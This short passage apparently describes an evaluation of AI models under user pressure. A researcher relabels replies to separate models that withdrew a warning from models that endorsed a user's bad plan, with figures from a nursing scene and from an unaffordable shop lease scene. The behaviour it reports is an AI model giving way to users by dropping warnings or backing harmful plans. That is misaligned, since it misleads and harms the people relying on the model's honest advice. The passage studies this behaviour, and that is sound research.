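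Parikh had the replies relabelled to separate models that endorsed a bad plan from models that only took back their warning. In the nursing scene, 87% of the models that gave way had only taken back their warning. In another new scene, about a shop lease the user couldn't afford, the figure was 40%, so most had endorsed the plan. The next version of the test could score the two behaviours separately.
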